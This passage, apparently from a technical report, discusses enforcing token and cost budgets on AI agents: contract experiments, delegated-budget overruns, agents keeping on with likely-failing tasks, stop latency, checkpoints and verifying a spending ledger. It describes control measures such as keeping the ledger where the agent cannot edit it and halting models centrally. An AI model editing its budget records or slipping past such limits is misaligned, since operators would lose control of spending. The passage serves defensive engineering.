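6. Weighted success criteria, with a threshold the agent has to reach.
7. Conditions that end the work even if the agent hasn't succeeded.

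They tested the framework in four experiments:

| Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 70 problems, with and without a contract | 90% fewer tokens with a contract |
| Writing research reports | 50 topics, with and without contracts for three agents | No delegated budgets above the parent's |
| Solving logic puzzles | 50 puzzles under three contracts | 70% solved under the tightest contract, 86% under the loosest |
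| Handling crisis communications | 24 scenarios, with and without a contract | 23% fewer tokens, with no significant difference in quality |

In the coding experiment, one agent wrote a program and another tested it and asked for changes. The contract allowed 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and the agents could see how much they had left. Without a contract, they had up to six rounds and no token limit. The contract reduced average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and the standard deviation from about 73,000 tokens to about 3,200.

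No run reached the 50,000-token limit, because a single run that did would have made the variance about three times as high as Ye and Tan report. These savings must therefore have come from the other differences, such as fewer rounds and the information about the remaining budget. The agents solved 52.9% of the 70 problems with a contract and 60.0% without one. This difference of five problems isn't statistically significant, but the experiment is too small to rule out a real loss.

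The research experiment shows that delegating a budget does not enforce it. The delegated budgets never added up to more than the total of 100,000 tokens, but one agent with a limit of 40,000 had used 56,000 when the framework stopped it. Ye and Tan explain that their framework can count a call's tokens only after the call returns, so it can block the next call but cannot stop the current one from exceeding the limit.

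*GateTruth* (2026) describes the same problem in its tests of AI agents on chip design. It checks tokens, time and tool calls only between actions, so one long call can exceed any of these limits. The remedy is to keep this check and also reserve part of the budget before each call. Khan found that Agent Contracts' software can also refuse a call in advance, and it didn't exceed its limit when used this way.

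Ye and Tan surveyed eight existing frameworks. They report that seven fully support token limits and LangGraph supports them partially, but that none has a cost budget or a rule for delegated budgets. Their finding on cost budgets may be too strict for Amazon Bedrock, since Khan reports that Bedrock can limit the cost of a session.

### How well documented the $47,000 loop is

Ye and Tan use the $47,000 clarification loop to motivate their framework, citing a November 2025 article on the website Tech Startups. Anhaia writes in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* that the story first appeared on the blogging site Medium.

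The story seems to come from the company GetOnStack. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarises the company's account, in which the weekly costs are $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400. These add up to $25,658, not $47,000. ZenML notes that the account promotes GetOnStack's own product for preventing such failures. The $47,000 total is therefore best treated as unverified.

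Khan collected 63 confirmed, better-documented incidents from public bug reports. In one, a Claude Code user lost $235 in four days. Another user reported about $2,150 in unintended spending. Khan searched specifically for such failures, so the collection shows that they recur but not how common they are.

Anhaia suggests stopping an agent when it sends the same request to the same tool twice. This check could have ended the clarification loop almost at once if the agents repeated themselves exactly. But it would miss a request that was slightly reworded, and it could stop a legitimate retry. A budget stops loops whether the requests are identical or reworded, although it does so later.

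### Telling the model its budget

Telling a model its budget does not replace a hard limit. Ye and Tan cite research by Han and colleagues which found that models often exceed a budget in their instructions when it is tight. Ye and Tan's own coding experiment suggests that budget information can still lower average use, but a lower average does not guarantee that every run stays within the budget.

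Agents are also poor at recognising when to give up. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, had five leading agents estimate at each step how much more budget they needed, and warn the user if they were unlikely to finish. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept working on tasks that were likely to fail. Budget awareness correlated only weakly with general ability (about 0.35). Training improved budget awareness, so future models may waste less, but the harness still has to enforce the limit.

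### Costs that continue after a stop

As with the caps, the operator has to keep the ledger where the agent cannot edit it.

Even then, stopping the agent may not stop everything it started. Suppose it rents a server for $4 an hour and its run ends ten minutes later. The server keeps costing $96 a day until someone shuts it down. A reservation can cover such costs only if they have a maximum. The harness can reserve $8 for a server that shuts itself down after two hours, but it should refuse a request for a server with no set shutdown time. The same applies to background jobs and scheduled tasks.

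A stop also takes time to take effect. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the models running on the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The ledger agent from the first section spent $50,000 within an hour, or about $14 a second. At that rate, it would spend almost $500 in 35 seconds.

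Deciding to stop an agent can take much longer than stopping it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI halts a process after a security alert if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The ledger agent would spend $25,000 in that time. OpenAI designed these procedures for safety and security, but any budget that relies on an alert and a human decision has the same kind of delay. Reservations avoid this delay for model calls, because R already includes the full cost of every call in progress.

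The enforcer can also fail. OpenAI built Control Room so that model output stops if Control Room goes down. A budget enforcer can follow the same principle by letting no call start without its approval. It should also save each reservation to disk before sending the call, so that a crash cannot erase the record of money it may already have spent.

After a crash, the harness may not know whether its last action succeeded. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) presents a system for running agents that marks the outcome of such an action as unknown and doesn't simply repeat it. Repeating a payment, for example, could pay the same bill twice. The system can check the outcome with the outside service, but only if the service offers a way to do so.

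### Stopping without losing the work

A hard limit can interrupt an agent just before it finishes. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether agents can build cheap tools that reproduce their own abilities. The harness stopped each agent after 5 million tokens, and many reached that limit. Some of those did much better when they could continue. Other agents produced poor tools without reaching the limit, so a larger budget would not have helped them.

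Saving checkpoints, which are states from which work can resume, reduces the work lost when a program is stopped. If a script processes 40,000 entries and saves its position every 1,000, stopping it loses the work on at most 1,000 entries. The ledger must not be part of the checkpoint. Otherwise, an agent that had spent $90 could return to a state in which it had spent $10 and spend the same $80 again. Similarly, restoring a checkpoint in Zhang's system doesn't bring back permissions that the operator has since withdrawn.

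A checkpoint doesn't repair half-finished changes. To prevent them, the script can use a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect either completely or not at all. The database discards the changes if the script stops before confirming them. If the script saves its position in the same transaction as each group of 1,000 entries, a stop can't leave entries processed but not recorded. Releasing locks alone would not give this protection, as with programs in the Linux kernel.

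Neither a transaction nor working on a copy of a file can undo effects on outside services, and Zhang doesn't claim that the system reverses them. If stopping partway through a series of steps would do harm, the harness can reserve enough for all of them before the first one starts. For example, if an agent books a trip in three calls of up to $0.90 each, the harness can reserve $2.70, plus the price of the tickets and the cost of cancelling them in case a later step fails.

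Another approach is to use an anytime algorithm, which produces an answer early and keeps improving it, so it can stop at any moment and still return a usable answer. A route planner, for example, can start with any valid route and then look for shorter ones. Ye and Tan contrast this with a contract algorithm, which is given its budget in advance and may have no usable answer if it stops early.

Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein showed in 1991 that a contract algorithm becomes an anytime one if it is run repeatedly with larger budgets. Suppose the program runs for 1 minute, then starts again with 2 minutes, then 4, 8 and 16, and keeps the best answer so far. These runs finish after 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 minutes. If the operator stops the program after 30 minutes, it has an answer from the 8-minute run. Once the first run is over, the longest finished run has lasted at least a quarter of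 the elapsed time.

A coding agent can work similarly. It first writes a simple program that passes some tests, then replaces it only with versions that pass more. The harness should keep the best version outside the agent's working folder so that an unfinished edit can't damage it. The harness can also warn the agent before the budget runs out. With a $100 limit, for instance, it could prompt the agent to finish at $95, leaving the last $5 for saving and describing the results.

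### Which parts can be verified

The ledger is small enough to verify formally. It has two numbers and a few operations without loops, and the property to prove is the one-line invariant. The core of Khan's library is about 225 lines long. Khan verified 66 conditions with Verus, a proof tool for Rust, but no outside expert has audited the result.

These proofs cover the source code. Khan leaves open whether the compiled program also stays within the limit, and estimated in June 2026 that proving that it does would take one person about a year. The estimate may already be too high, given how quickly Anthropic's model wrote its proofs about compiled code.

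The code that forwards calls to the provider must never send a call without a reservation. This is the important property, and it is simple even though the code is larger than the ledger. Engineers can make this property easier to verify by moving the forwarding code into a separate program that does nothing else and has the only password for the paid service.

The surrounding software is much harder to verify. Zhang's list of what the operator has to trust includes the operating system, the Python interpreter, the storage system and every administrator who can edit the database. A proof about the operator's software also can't show that the provider will respect the output cap or bill correctly. Khan therefore recommends adding a spending limit on the provider's side, which no code on the operator's computers can bypass. Such a limit usually applies to a whole account, so the operator still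 needs a ledger to divide the money among agents.
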